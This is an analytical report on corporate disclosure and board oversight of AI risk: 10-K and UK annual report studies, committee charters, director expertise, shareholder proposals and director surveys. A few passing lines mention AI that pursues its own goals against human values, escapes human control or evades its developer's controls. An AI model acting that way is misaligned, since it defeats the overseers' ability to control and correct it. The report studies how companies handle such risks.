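The broadest evidence on American companies comes from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), a search of more than 30,000 Form 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". In reports on 2020, 4 percent of companies used one of these terms in the risk factors. By the reports on 2024, the share was 43 percent, about seven times the share for 2022. The researchers checked 385 random matches and found only two unrelated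 to AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the search missed, so the true shares may be a little higher.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), funded by the British government's AI Security Institute, examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies in Britain. Software picked out the passages that contained AI terms, and a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sorted them. A passage counted as mentioning AI risk only if it presented AI as the source of a possible harm. By that test, 2.8 percent of the reports published in 2020 mentioned AI risk, compared with 4.8 percent in 2022 and 41.2 percent in 2025.

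A third series, from a business think tank called the Conference Board, tracks how many S&P 500 companies disclose AI risks. The S&P 500 is an index of large American companies. The share was 12 percent in 2023 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, 58 percent in 2024. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* put the 2025 share at 72 percent, based on filings available by August 15. Its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, released in April 2026, put the 2025 share at 83 percent, using data as of December.

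The Maastricht researchers label a report by the year it covers, while Jaworski and Sutton use the year of publication. A report on 2024 usually comes out in early 2025, so the table below arranges all three series by year of publication.

| Published in | All US companies that file 10-Ks | UK listed companies | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4% | 4.2% | – |
| 2023 | about 6% | 9.8% | 12% |
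| 2024 | – | 30.4% | 58% |
| 2025 | 43% | 41.2% | 72%, later 83% |

The largest jump came in 2024 in both series that include a figure for that year. Jaworski and Sutton point out that 2024 was the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release, since most reports published in 2023 covered financial years that ended in 2022. Large European companies followed a similar path. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a clear upturn after 2023 among the S&P Europe 350.

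The timing suggests that ChatGPT set off the rise, but around the same time Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, was warning companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI could do, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Some companies probably added a paragraph on AI only because others had. None of the studies separates these causes.

The rise continued into 2026. Of the 339 British reports that Jaworski and Sutton had collected by April, 66.4 percent mentioned AI risk. But those reports came from only 207 companies, and companies that publish early in the year may differ from the rest.

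### Why the percentages differ

Company size accounts for much of the gap between 43 percent and 83 percent. In Britain in 2025, 68.6 percent of FTSE 100 companies' reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4 percent of those from AIM, London's market for smaller companies. AIM has lighter governance rules, and its companies have fewer staff to write about emerging risks. Jaworski and Sutton's data supplier held only about 28 percent of AIM companies' reports, so the AIM figure is less certain. In the United States, 85 percent of the Fortune 100 included AI in their risk factors by August 2025, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) in The Pomerantz Monitor, a newsletter from a law firm that represents investors.

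Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI. Fortune notes that the S&P 500 series includes robotics and automation. Jaworski and Sutton ignored "automation" on its own, as well as phrases such as "data analytics" and "digital transformation". A manufacturer that warned about faulty factory robots might count in the first series but not the second.

The studies also differ in what they count as a risk. The Maastricht team's 43 percent includes any company that used an AI term anywhere in its risk factors. When the team later read 495 of the matching sentences, 51 were headings or vague remarks that described no risk. Jaworski and Sutton's test is stricter. When they tightened it further to count only passages that explicitly attributed the risk to AI, the British figure for 2025 fell from 41.2 to 30.3 percent.

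Even studies of the same companies can disagree. In *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties*, Greaves (2025) of the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, compared the risk factors that S&P 500 companies had filed by May 1, 2025 with those in their previous reports. He found that 380 companies, or about 76 percent, had added or expanded text on AI risk in a single year, yet the Conference Board found that only 72 percent were disclosing any AI risk three months later. Greaves also counted 193 companies, about 39 percent, that had added or expanded warnings about malicious people using AI, while the Conference Board found that only 20 percent disclosed AI-related cybersecurity risk. The two organizations must have used different criteria, but neither summary explains exactly what they were.

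The increase in the 2025 figure from 72 to 83 percent is also hard to interpret. Part of it could come from companies whose financial year ends in summer or autumn, because they file after August. But 11 percentage points is about 55 companies, and the April release does not say whether the method changed.

The methods differ in so many ways that a ten-point gap between two studies means little. The evidence for a rise is much stronger, because the rise appears in every series and is far larger than the gaps between studies.

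### What companies warn about

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the 2024 filings of 50 companies to see what the sentences were about. They chose the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time in their risk factors but not in their business descriptions. Two researchers separately labeled each sentence and agreed between 82 and 95.5 percent of the time, depending on the category.

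Legal risks took up the most space, with an average of 11 sentences per filing, followed by competition with eight. Risks that also concern society, such as fraud, bias and unreliable systems, averaged five sentences, and reputation two. These are some of the warnings from companies that mainly use AI:

- Baker Hughes, which makes equipment for the energy industry, wrote that cyberattacks were "expected to accelerate on a global basis in both frequency and magnitude", partly because attackers use AI.
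- Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that AI systems often don't show how they turn inputs into outputs, and that nobody at the fund or its companies "can fully validate this process and its accuracy".
- Cognizant, an IT services company, warned that testing AI applications for security, accuracy and bias takes costly work that could reduce its profit margins.

All three are real problems, and Blackstone's warning is fairly candid. But each concerns damage that a large company could normally survive.

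The Conference Board's 2025 count ranks the subjects differently, with reputation first at 38 percent of companies. The difference probably comes from how the two studies categorize text rather than from what companies wrote. The Conference Board counts a failed AI project as a reputational risk if the company warns that customers may lose trust, whereas the Maastricht team might have put much of the same text under competition.

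Greaves's comparison of consecutive filings shows how quickly companies take up a new subject. In one year, the number of S&P 500 companies citing deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) rose from 16 to 40. The number citing the EU's AI Act rose from 21 to 67, and the number citing biased AI rose from 70 to 146. Greaves relied partly on language models and compared only two years. Still, these increases make it hard to argue that companies leave a subject out simply because they copy last year's text.

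British companies have also broadened their warnings about AI. In 2025 the most common category was competition and strategy, at 27.4 percent of all reports, followed by cybersecurity at 25.7 percent and technical failures at 24.2 percent. The number of reports citing misinformation and deepfakes rose from one in 2020 to 162 in 2025. Among the largest companies, the accounting firm Deloitte found in 2026 that 72 of 75 FTSE 100 reports mentioned AI, and that those that treated it as a risk overwhelmingly linked it to cybersecurity.

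Companies write almost entirely about harm that AI might cause. Jaworski and Sutton's software flagged past harm from AI in only seven of the 9,821 reports. They read the flagged passages and found that four of the seven reports described a real incident. AI has surely caused more incidents than that at 1,362 companies over six years, so annual reports are a poor source of information about past incidents.

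### Warnings that AI could end a business

None of these studies has a category for transformative scenarios. The nearest is Jaworski and Sutton's competition and strategy category, which rose from 3.1 percent of reports in 2022 to 27.4 percent in 2025. It includes the risk that AI makes a company's business model obsolete, but also the risks that rivals use AI better or that the company adopts it too slowly.

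Those are very different warnings. An accounting firm that warns it may adopt AI more slowly than its competitors is assuming that clients will keep paying accountants, and it can respond by buying better software. If it warns instead that clients may use AI to do their own tax returns at almost no cost, better software won't solve the problem, and the board has to consider selling something else. Both warnings would count toward the 27.4 percent, so the share of companies that warn about obsolescence is probably smaller, perhaps much smaller.

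The American counts have the same problem. Greaves found 168 companies that had added or expanded text on competitive risk from AI. The competitive warnings the Maastricht team read were about falling behind in innovation, losing market share to new AI competitors and having to make large, uncertain investments. Some of these companies may have had the end of their industry in mind, but the categories don't separate them from the rest.

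Deloitte gives only one example that goes further than a warning. Just under half of the companies in its sample described choices between competing priorities, and one of these was between a streamlined business led by AI and a business with several brands led by people. A board that makes this choice treats AI as part of deciding what the company should be. Deloitte does not describe how the board made the decision.

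Companies seldom present job losses to investors as a risk, although they are the part of a transformation that the public hears most about. Greaves (2025) reports in *Their capital at risk* that risks to jobs "rarely feature". The Maastricht team found that none of its 50 companies disclosed the displacement of workers by AI, although it placed one company under a related heading, the devaluation of human effort. In Britain, the share of reports that mention risks to the workforce rose from 0.3 percent in 2020 to 8.5 percent in 2025, but that category also includes skills shortages and the need to retrain staff.

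Researchers find more about AI's effects on jobs when they look beyond financial reports. Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed more than 200 documents from 25 technology companies and 25 others in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies. The documents included sustainability reports and AI policies as well as financial filings. About a third of the companies wrote something about AI's effects on workers, but only 18 percent did so in a financial report.

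The materiality test explains much of this, because it covers only investors' losses. If a company replaces half its staff with AI, its shareholders may gain, so a report that doesn't mention job losses reveals little about whether the board expects a transformation. Not mentioning obsolescence reveals more, because shareholders would bear that loss.

### Warnings of catastrophe

The Maastricht team labeled risks to society using a taxonomy from MIT researchers that was suitable for finding warnings of catastrophe. The taxonomy has separate headings for AI with dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human values, and risks that arise when many AI systems interact. No sentence from any of the 50 companies fell under these headings. The sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which both develop and use advanced AI.

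One heading in the taxonomy combines cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm, and 27 of the 50 companies had at least one sentence under it. But the researchers describe the misuse that companies wrote about as cyberattacks and fraud, and they give the Baker Hughes warning as their example. The total therefore doesn't show that half of these companies warned investors about mass harm.

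Fifty companies is also a small sample for finding something rare. If one company in 20 had warned about dangerous capabilities, a random group of 20 would have included no such company more than a third of the time. The researchers searched the full set of filings for "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI" but give no separate count for these terms. They did not search for "superintelligence", "existential" or "loss of control". Some of the other companies may have used these words, particularly in later filings, because the ones studied cover 2024 and public discussion of such scenarios has grown since then.

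The British study covers far more reports but can't settle the question either. Its ten risk categories are competition and strategy, cybersecurity, technical failures, regulation, reputation and ethics, suppliers, misinformation, the workforce, the environment, and national security. None is for loss of control or mass harm. If a company warned that an AI system might escape human control, the software would probably classify the passage under technical failures or national security, and the category's total would not distinguish it from other warnings.

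Jaworski and Sutton tested whether their list of ten categories was missing anything. They had a language model label 100 risk passages in its own words, and it succeeded with 96. Every theme fitted one of the ten categories. This suggests that catastrophic warnings are uncommon in British reports, but the sample was too small to rule them out. If one in every 100 passages across the reports were about catastrophe, there would still be a 38 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 96.

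The Partnership on AI's review includes a related category, AI's effects on national or global security. Three of the 25 technology companies wrote about these effects, and none of the other 25 companies did. The reviewers counted borderline cases as disclosures, so an overly strict test probably doesn't explain the low figure. Because they chose companies from a mix of industries, their percentages don't describe companies in general.

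### How specific the warnings are

A company can mention a risk without telling readers anything useful about it, so Jaworski and Sutton had their software rate each passage on a three-level scale.

| Level | What the passage contains | The researchers' example |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | General words that would fit almost any company | AI is changing fast and "may impact our business" |
| Moderate | A particular area of risk, but no mechanism or response | AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" |
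| Substantive | A specific mechanism, together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | A company sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date |

In 2025, 643 British reports mentioned AI risk. The researchers rated 67 of them substantive, which is 10.4 percent of those reports and 4.3 percent of all reports that year. They rated about 79 percent of the 643 moderate and 11 percent boilerplate. Most of these 643 reports name a type of risk but don't explain how it would cause harm or what the company is doing about it.

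The share of annual reports that discuss AI risk substantively has risen from 0.9 percent in 2022. But the share that mention the risk at all has grown faster, so the gap between the two has widened from about 4 percentage points to 37.

The 4.3 percent figure may understate how many reports contain at least one substantive passage, because each report gets the rating that most of its passages have, with ties going to the higher level. For example, a report with one detailed paragraph about a dangerous failure and four vague ones about regulation counts as moderate.

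The ratings are also less reliable than the basic counts. The researchers checked their software against 474 passages labeled by a single person, from 30 reports by 15 large companies. None of the passages came from AIM companies. The software found 97 percent of the passages that described an AI risk, and 82 percent of the passages it flagged did describe one. It did much worse at sorting risks into the ten categories, where its labels and the person's overlapped by only about a third on average, partly because the software gave more labels per passage, many of them valid. Jaworski and Sutton treat the quality ratings as approximate, since people could reasonably disagree about where moderate ends and substantive begins.

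Even an accurate rating would not measure how important a warning is. The software's instructions require both a mechanism and a concrete response for the top level. If the accounting firm wrote that AI could take over the routine tax work that brings in 40 percent of its fees, but gave no plan, investors would learn a great deal, yet the warning would rate as moderate. A paragraph about quarterly checks of a chatbot for bias could rate as substantive. Companies therefore get higher ratings for describing risks they already control, which are unlikely to include catastrophic or transformative scenarios.

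Other researchers reached similar conclusions with less formal methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found generic language in all three of their groups, though they had no systematic way to measure it. Allison-Hope and colleagues noticed that some companies had only added the phrase "such as AI" to an existing warning, while others wrote whole paragraphs about AI. Many companies listed bias or privacy without saying how likely or severe the problem was. Some technology companies publish separate safety test results for their AI models, but the reviewers found that formal reports sometimes mentioned these documents without giving their findings.

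### Why the text is vague

National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". Lawyers have good reason to keep the language vague, because if a company describes a safeguard in detail and the safeguard fails, investors can quote the description in court. Caution may also explain why 26 percent of American companies mentioned AI in their risk factors for 2024 but not in the description of their business. Some may have added the warning because leaving it out looked riskier than including it.

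But the fear of lawsuits can also push companies toward detail. A 1995 US law protects many forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches "meaningful" warnings, and courts have often held that boilerplate doesn't qualify. A lawyer seeking as much protection as possible could also easily add a sentence on catastrophic AI. Legal caution is therefore a better explanation for warnings that lack detail than for missing warnings.

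Annual reports can give detail about uncertain events, so their format probably doesn't explain why so few are specific about AI risk. In the British data, 33.8 percent of the reports that described the company's own use of AI were substantive, three times the share for AI risk. The comparison isn't exact, because the scale requires a response as well as a mechanism when rating a risk. Disclosures on other subjects are better evidence. Deloitte found that some mining and energy companies gave fairly precise figures for the effects of different climate scenarios. Some companies exposed to tariffs tested whether they could survive a full trade war that led to worldwide stagflation (high inflation with little growth). Companies could describe a collapse in demand for accountants in the same way.

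A third explanation is that companies have little to report because they haven't yet worked out how to manage AI risk. They have had years of practice with climate reporting, partly because rules required it, whereas the SEC has no disclosure rules specifically for AI. Andrew Jones of the Conference Board said in its April 2026 release that many companies were still deciding who should oversee AI and how to report problems to senior people.

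Among British annual reports that mention AI risk, the share that discussed it substantively was about 12 percent in 2023, 11 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. If inexperience were the main cause of vague disclosure, that share should have risen as companies learned. But hundreds of reports mentioned AI risk for the first time in those years, so experienced companies may have improved while newcomers pulled the overall share down. Tracking the same companies from year to year could show whether this happened.

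In 2025, 58.8 percent of British annual reports did not mention AI risk. The explanation most favorable to the companies is that they considered the risk and correctly decided it was not material. Some surely did, and many may have had little to do with AI.

A company that only uses AI can reasonably defend saying nothing about catastrophe in its annual report, because its lawyers can treat catastrophe as a generic risk. Readers can't tell from the filing whether anyone at the company considered the risk before leaving it out.

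The defense is much weaker for a transformation that would take away the company's customers. The Conference Board's April release includes a survey of 130 executives, mostly from American public companies, in which 75 percent expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. That could help some businesses and ruin others. If an executive expects such disruption and runs a company that sells hours of office work, a sentence about "rapid technological change" leaves out a specific, material risk.

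## What proxy statements and committee charters show

Investors can look in a company's proxy statement and committee charters to learn who is responsible for considering AI. The annual report includes warnings about AI among its risk factors, but these don't identify who is responsible. A charter is a short document, usually on the company's website, in which the board sets out a committee's standing duties.

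In 2025 about a fifth of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their board or one of its committees oversaw AI, compared with fewer than 2 percent in 2022–23. Even among the largest companies, few disclosed how often managers reported to directors about AI. Shareholders have pressed companies on AI since 2023, but mostly about misinformation, data, energy use and jobs.

### How many boards oversee AI

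Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advises investors on how to vote at company meetings, and its sister business ISS-Corporate sells governance services to companies. ISS-Corporate (2024) found that roughly 15 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in proxy statements filed between September 2022 and September 2023. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) reports a figure of 8 percent, or 245 of 3,048 US companies. The second count covers a larger group of companies, so the lower figure does not by itself show that oversight shrank.

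The two counts use different definitions and cover different companies. The 2024 count included any company that disclosed board or committee responsibility for AI, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board, which need not include any directors. Most of the companies it counted qualified because of a director's expertise. Thirteen percent of the S&P 500 had such a director, while only 1.6 percent, or about eight companies, explicitly disclosed board or committee oversight. The 2026 count includes only oversight by the board, and it covers about 2,500 smaller companies as well as the S&P 500.

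In 2026, ISS found that 481 of the 3,048 companies, or 16 percent, had at least one director with AI skills. If ISS and ISS-Corporate judge those skills in the same way, all 481 would have qualified under the broader 2024 definition. The 2026 figure comparable to the 2024 one would then be at least 16 percent, even though the group now includes many small companies.

Counts limited to the S&P 500 show a steep rise. Rizak and Lomax (2025), in *AI in Focus in 2025*, repeated ISS-Corporate's broad count for 2024 and found that the share had passed 31 percent. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* reports board oversight at 22 percent of these companies in 2025, probably by the narrow measure, since the broad one was already higher in 2024.

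| Companies and period | Broad definition | Board or committee oversight only |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, September 2022 to September 2023 | 15% | 1.6% |
| S&P 500, 2024 | over 31% | 11% or just under 14% |
| S&P 500, 2025 | – | 22% |
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | at least 16% | 8% |

The table lists two figures for 2024 because Rizak and Lomax report both without explaining the difference. By either figure, the share grew several-fold in about a year.

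Larger companies disclose more. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Sarah Wenger of Glass Lewis, another firm that advises investors on voting, reports that 54 percent of S&P 100 companies disclosed board or committee oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements. If about 110 of the 245 companies that ISS found are in the S&P 500 (22 percent of the index), then only about 5 percent of the companies ISS studied outside the index disclosed any. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of data.

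No SEC rule specifically requires disclosure about AI, so a board may discuss it without the company reporting that it does. The rise in disclosure from 1.6 to 22 percent therefore includes both companies whose boards had newly taken up AI and companies whose boards already discussed it but had not reported it, and outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart.

### Directors with AI experience

Companies have also begun to present their directors as knowledgeable about AI. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, by Henderson and Smith of the accounting firm EY, reports that 37 percent of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with AI experience in the 2026 proxy season, up from 11 percent in 2022. The share of all S&P 500 directors credited with such experience rose from 1 percent to 5 percent. On boards of about ten people, those figures imply that most companies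 with any such director have only one.

The Conference Board reports a much lower figure, with disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rising from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025. The 2.7 percent almost certainly refers to directors, although one line of the release makes this unclear by placing it beside a percentage of companies. If it referred to companies, only 13 or 14 of the S&P 500 would have had a director with AI expertise in 2025, whereas Rizak and Lomax found such directors at 20 percent of S&P 500 companies in 2024.

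Part of the gap between 2.7 and 5 percent comes from timing, because the Conference Board's data end in December 2025, before most companies filed the proxy statements that EY counted. The definitions also differ, since EY counts any "experience" that a company cites and the Conference Board counts "expertise". But EY's figure for 2022 was 1 percent, lower than the Conference Board's 1.5 percent for 2021. One explanation that fits both series is that companies have recently begun to mention more limited AI experience, which EY counts but the Conference Board does not.

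Some of that experience is slight. *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) lists examples that EY found among the Fortune 100, including a chief executive's work on AI growth initiatives and a certificate in AI ethics. ISS-Corporate counts past employment at a company in AI "or relevant industry" as expertise. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, a study of 80 Fortune 100 companies in 2025, found that most companies that added AI to a director's biography did so for someone already on the board, so the percentages have risen faster than boards have recruited people who know about AI.

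These definitions all treat AI as a single field. A director who has run a software business may be a good judge of whether AI will take away an accounting firm's clients, but may know nothing about how a model could evade its developer's controls or help someone make a pathogen. None of the counts shows how many directors could assess a catastrophic scenario.

### Which committee gets AI

Of the 80 companies in EY's study, 40 percent had made at least one board committee responsible for AI, up from 11 percent in 2024. The audit committee was the most common choice, at 21 percent of companies. Other committees, such as technology, risk, compliance or governance, were responsible at a combined 25 percent. The figures add up to more than 40 percent because some companies use both.

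Other companies assign AI oversight to the full board. Wenger found that, among the S&P 100 companies that disclosed oversight, 63 percent assigned it to a committee and 37 percent to the full board. Rizak and Lomax report that in the S&P 500, the full board overtook the audit and risk committees as the most common choice in 2024. Only 17 percent of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10 percent in 2018, according to Henderson and Smith.

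Choosing an audit committee has some advantages. Its members are used to asking for proof and can call on the internal auditors. If the DNA company's head of screening claimed that the screening system worked, an audit committee would know how to commission a test.

Audit committees were already busy with the accounts before AI arrived. In 2025, 78 percent of the companies in EY's study also assigned them cybersecurity oversight. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) mentions a concern that new risks are overloading these committees, and that this may be contributing to a rise in accounting errors.

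Suppose an audit committee meets eight times a year for three hours and spends half an hour each quarter on AI. That gives AI two of its 24 hours. In that time the members have to cover privacy, biased software, suppliers, new regulations and AI-assisted cyberattacks, all of which are likely to cause problems within the year. To discuss a scenario with the lowest likelihood score, they would have to take time from something that managers expect to happen.

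Audit committees are also limited by their members' skills. The New York Stock Exchange requires every audit committee member to be financially literate, and companies must disclose whether at least one member is a financial expert. No similar rule requires anyone on the committee to understand AI. Members are well prepared to ask whether an AI system has put errors into the accounts, but they have no particular training in anticipating how a customer might misuse a product without affecting the accounts.

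Transformative scenarios fit an audit committee badly for a different reason, which is that they raise questions of strategy for the full board, such as whether an accounting firm should change what it sells. If the audit committee treats AI as a matter of controls, it may do its job well while nobody considers whether the business will still have customers. A company can avoid this by making the full board responsible for strategy and a committee responsible for controls.

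EY also found that companies tend to describe AI oversight more fully, and more often write it into the committee's charter, when they assign it to a committee other than audit. This doesn't prove that those committees do the job better, since a company that sets up a technology committee probably already takes AI more seriously.

### How companies word the duty

Proxy statements from six large companies show what these descriptions contain. The companies are in different lines of business, and none is an AI developer. Wenger quotes the 2025 statements of Citigroup and Lockheed Martin. *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America* (Chen, 2026) summarizes the statements that Visa, Accenture, Intuit and Palo Alto Networks filed in late 2025.

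| Company | Business | Who oversees AI | What the description covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Banking | Technology committee | Trends that may affect strategy, and management's policies on generative AI |
| Lockheed Martin | Defense | Full board, with some subjects assigned to three committees | AI in accounting and in classified programs, and training in AI ethics |
| Visa | Payments | Full board, with AI risks assigned to the audit and risk committee | AI as part of general risk management and strategic planning |
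| Accenture | Consulting | Audit committee, which updates the board | Exposure to AI risks, alongside a compliance program for responsible AI |
| Intuit | Financial software | Board and its audit and risk committee, above an internal AI committee | Six principles, including fairness, privacy and security |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | No committee named in Chen's summary | A policy on responsible use with six principles |

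None of these passages and summaries mentions a severe scenario. Citigroup's wording comes closest to covering a transformative one, because a committee that reviews "trends that may affect the Company's strategy" could reasonably discuss whether a line of banking might disappear, though it doesn't have to. The committee also oversees and reviews "information from management" about generative AI, so its view of the subject depends on what management chooses to provide.

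Lockheed Martin's classified business and security committee "regularly assesses AI matters" in secret programs. Because the company makes weapons, those matters could include how much an AI system may do without a human decision. These could be the company's discussions most relevant to catastrophe, but they are closed to outsiders, and investors can learn little beyond which directors are responsible.

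The wording is also vague about timing. Lockheed's and Accenture's committees both consider AI "regularly", which could mean every month or every other year. None of the passages sets a trigger for escalation, though a charter could. The DNA company's charter, for example, might require management to tell the committee within two days if tests show that a customer can use AI to get a dangerous order past the screening system, even if no one has tried.

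The full filings and charters of these six companies may contain more, but EY found a similar pattern in a larger sample. In 2025, only 9 percent of the companies in its study, or about seven out of 80, mentioned how often management reported to directors about AI, and only 8 percent identified an executive who did the reporting.

The same companies disclosed far more about cybersecurity. Ninety-nine percent wrote something about how often directors received reports on it, and 60 percent said this happened at least annually or quarterly. In 2021, only 56 percent of the Fortune 100 companies that EY studied had written anything about frequency. EY notes that the SEC has since begun to require companies to disclose how their boards oversee cyber risk. Companies can evidently describe a reporting line when a rule requires it, so the missing detail on AI may reflect the lack of a rule as much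 as the lack of a reporting line.

A charter shows which duties the board assigned to a committee, but not whether the committee carried them out. Some companies state in their proxy statements that a committee discussed AI during the year. This is some evidence that the discussion took place, because a company that invented it would risk a lawsuit. But the proxy statement doesn't disclose how long the discussion lasted or whether anyone mentioned the possibility of a disaster.

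An omission from a charter proves even less, because directors remain responsible for overseeing the company's major risks whether or not a charter lists them. In October 2025 Alphabet, the owner of Google, created a risk and compliance committee to give "specialized focus" to regulatory and operational risks (Alphabet, 2026). In the same month it removed oversight of civil and human rights from its committee charters, according to the supporting statement for a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The removal doesn't show whether directors stopped discussing the subject.

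### What shareholders have asked for

The Alphabet proposal was one of many. A federal rule, which the SEC now plans to withdraw, lets shareholders who own enough stock put a request to a vote at the annual meeting. Boards usually recommend voting against these proposals, and even a majority vote is normally not binding.

Most shareholder proposals on AI have asked for a report. In the first to attract wide attention, investment funds of the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI. The SEC ruled that companies like Apple could not keep such proposals off the ballot, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2024 the proposal won nearly 40 percent of the vote, a share that few later proposals have approached.

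| Meeting | Company | Request | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Microsoft | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| February 2024 | Apple | Report on the company's use of AI | nearly 40% |
| May 2025 | Berkshire Hathaway | New committee of independent directors on AI | 3.6% |
| 2026 | Amazon | Report on how AI's energy demand affects climate targets | 18.4% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 12.3% |
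| 2026 | Alphabet | Responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% |

The Microsoft figure comes from Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes* and the Berkshire figure from PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*. The 2026 results come from Glass Lewis, which also found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, as the number of proposals grew.

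Investors have not necessarily lost interest in AI, since support for social and environmental proposals in general has also fallen (Hong, 2025, *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*). Special shares also give the founders 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta. If Alphabet's founders voted against the proposal on outside data and all other shareholders voted, about 26 percent of those shareholders' votes were in favor. The same calculation gives about 8 percent for the proposal on the audit committee's charter.

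That is still very little support for a change that would have been very easy to make. The Canadian group SHARE (2026) campaigned for investors to back adding formal oversight of AI to the charter. Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to overrule a board on how it organizes itself unless someone has identified a clear problem, and that some may have worried about overloading the audit committee. Investors who voted no may well have wanted Alphabet's directors to oversee AI through another committee.

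The Berkshire proposal asked for a new committee. Its sponsor, the activist investor Tulipshare, warned of data leaks, privacy intrusions, business disruption and human-rights abuses, according to The Star's *Berkshire shareholder calls for AI oversight panel* (2025). Warren Buffett, then Berkshire's chairman, had told shareholders the year before that he knew nothing about AI but thought it had enormous potential.

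Boards have mostly replied that shareholder proposals are unnecessary or badly drafted. One company that received the same AFL-CIO request as Apple called it "too vague" and warned that it could force the release of "competitively harmful information", according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024). Alphabet, Amazon and Meta answered the 2026 proposals on energy by pointing to their existing climate disclosures, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

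Companies sometimes agree to shareholders' requests before they reach a vote. SHARE withdrew a proposal at the health insurer UnitedHealth after the company promised a report on its guidelines, limits and complaint procedures for AI. A low average vote therefore understates what investors have obtained, although UnitedHealth's promise concerned everyday uses of AI.

Neither Hong's list of topics from 2022 to 2025 nor Glass Lewis's account of the 2026 season includes a proposal about superintelligence, loss of control of AI or an AI-caused catastrophe. The nearest topic on Hong's list is weapons development. Several proposals have touched on how AI transforms work. One asked Walmart to report on how AI affects its employees' well-being, and shareholders voted it down in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). That proposal did not address whether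 AI might undermine Walmart's business.

Shareholders could have filed such a proposal without it appearing in these lists, since Hong describes the topics as examples and both sources cover only proposals that reached a ballot. Companies have also been freer to exclude proposals since November 2025, when the SEC largely stopped ruling on disputes over them. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026, it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

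The gap may also be due to who files proposals. Rizak and Lomax found that unions, religious investors and funds with social or environmental goals were frequent sponsors in 2024. These sponsors brought their existing concerns to a new technology. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no public shareholders to raise the subject at an annual meeting.

At the end of November 2026, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group filed AI proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, the group writes that even the leading developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Its four proposals ask the companies to disclose the return they are earning on their AI spending.

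## What directors say in surveys

A proxy statement can name the committee in charge of AI without showing whether its members ever discuss it. In surveys, directors and executives are asked directly. Their answers show that AI moved quickly up boards' agendas in 2025 and 2026, and that respondents worry mostly about cyberattacks, errors and fraud. They show very little about catastrophic risks, because the published questions either treat AI as a single subject or focus on everyday harms.

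### How often boards discuss AI

Every quarter, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for American directors, asks respondents to choose up to five top business issues for their board's agenda in the next quarter. *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026) reports that 65 percent of the 132 public company directors who replied in the second half of June 2026 chose AI, up from 27 percent in early 2025. The share was nearly half in September 2025 (Sikora, 2025, *NACD Quarterly Survey, Q3 2025*). With 132 replies, the margin of error is about eight points either way, far less than the rise.

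Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, an AI model that is particularly good at finding security flaws in software, visibly affected the June answers. The share of directors choosing cybersecurity threats reached a record 43 percent, and some named Mythos in their comments. Boards can evidently react to a new AI capability within months. But these directors treated it as a cybersecurity problem, which their boards already knew how to assign to a committee.

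Other surveys measure how regularly boards discuss AI. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that more than 62 percent of respondents set aside time for the full board to discuss it. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a global survey, but it counts only those who discuss AI at every meeting. The two results are compatible, since a board that spends one hour a year on AI would count in the first survey but not the second.

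A board that spends an hour on AI might spend it on a plan for cutting call-center costs. In comments that NACD (2026) collected from private companies, one director complained that management had not prioritized making good use of AI and that the board was pushing for more. AI can therefore rank high on a board's agenda because directors want the company to adopt it faster.

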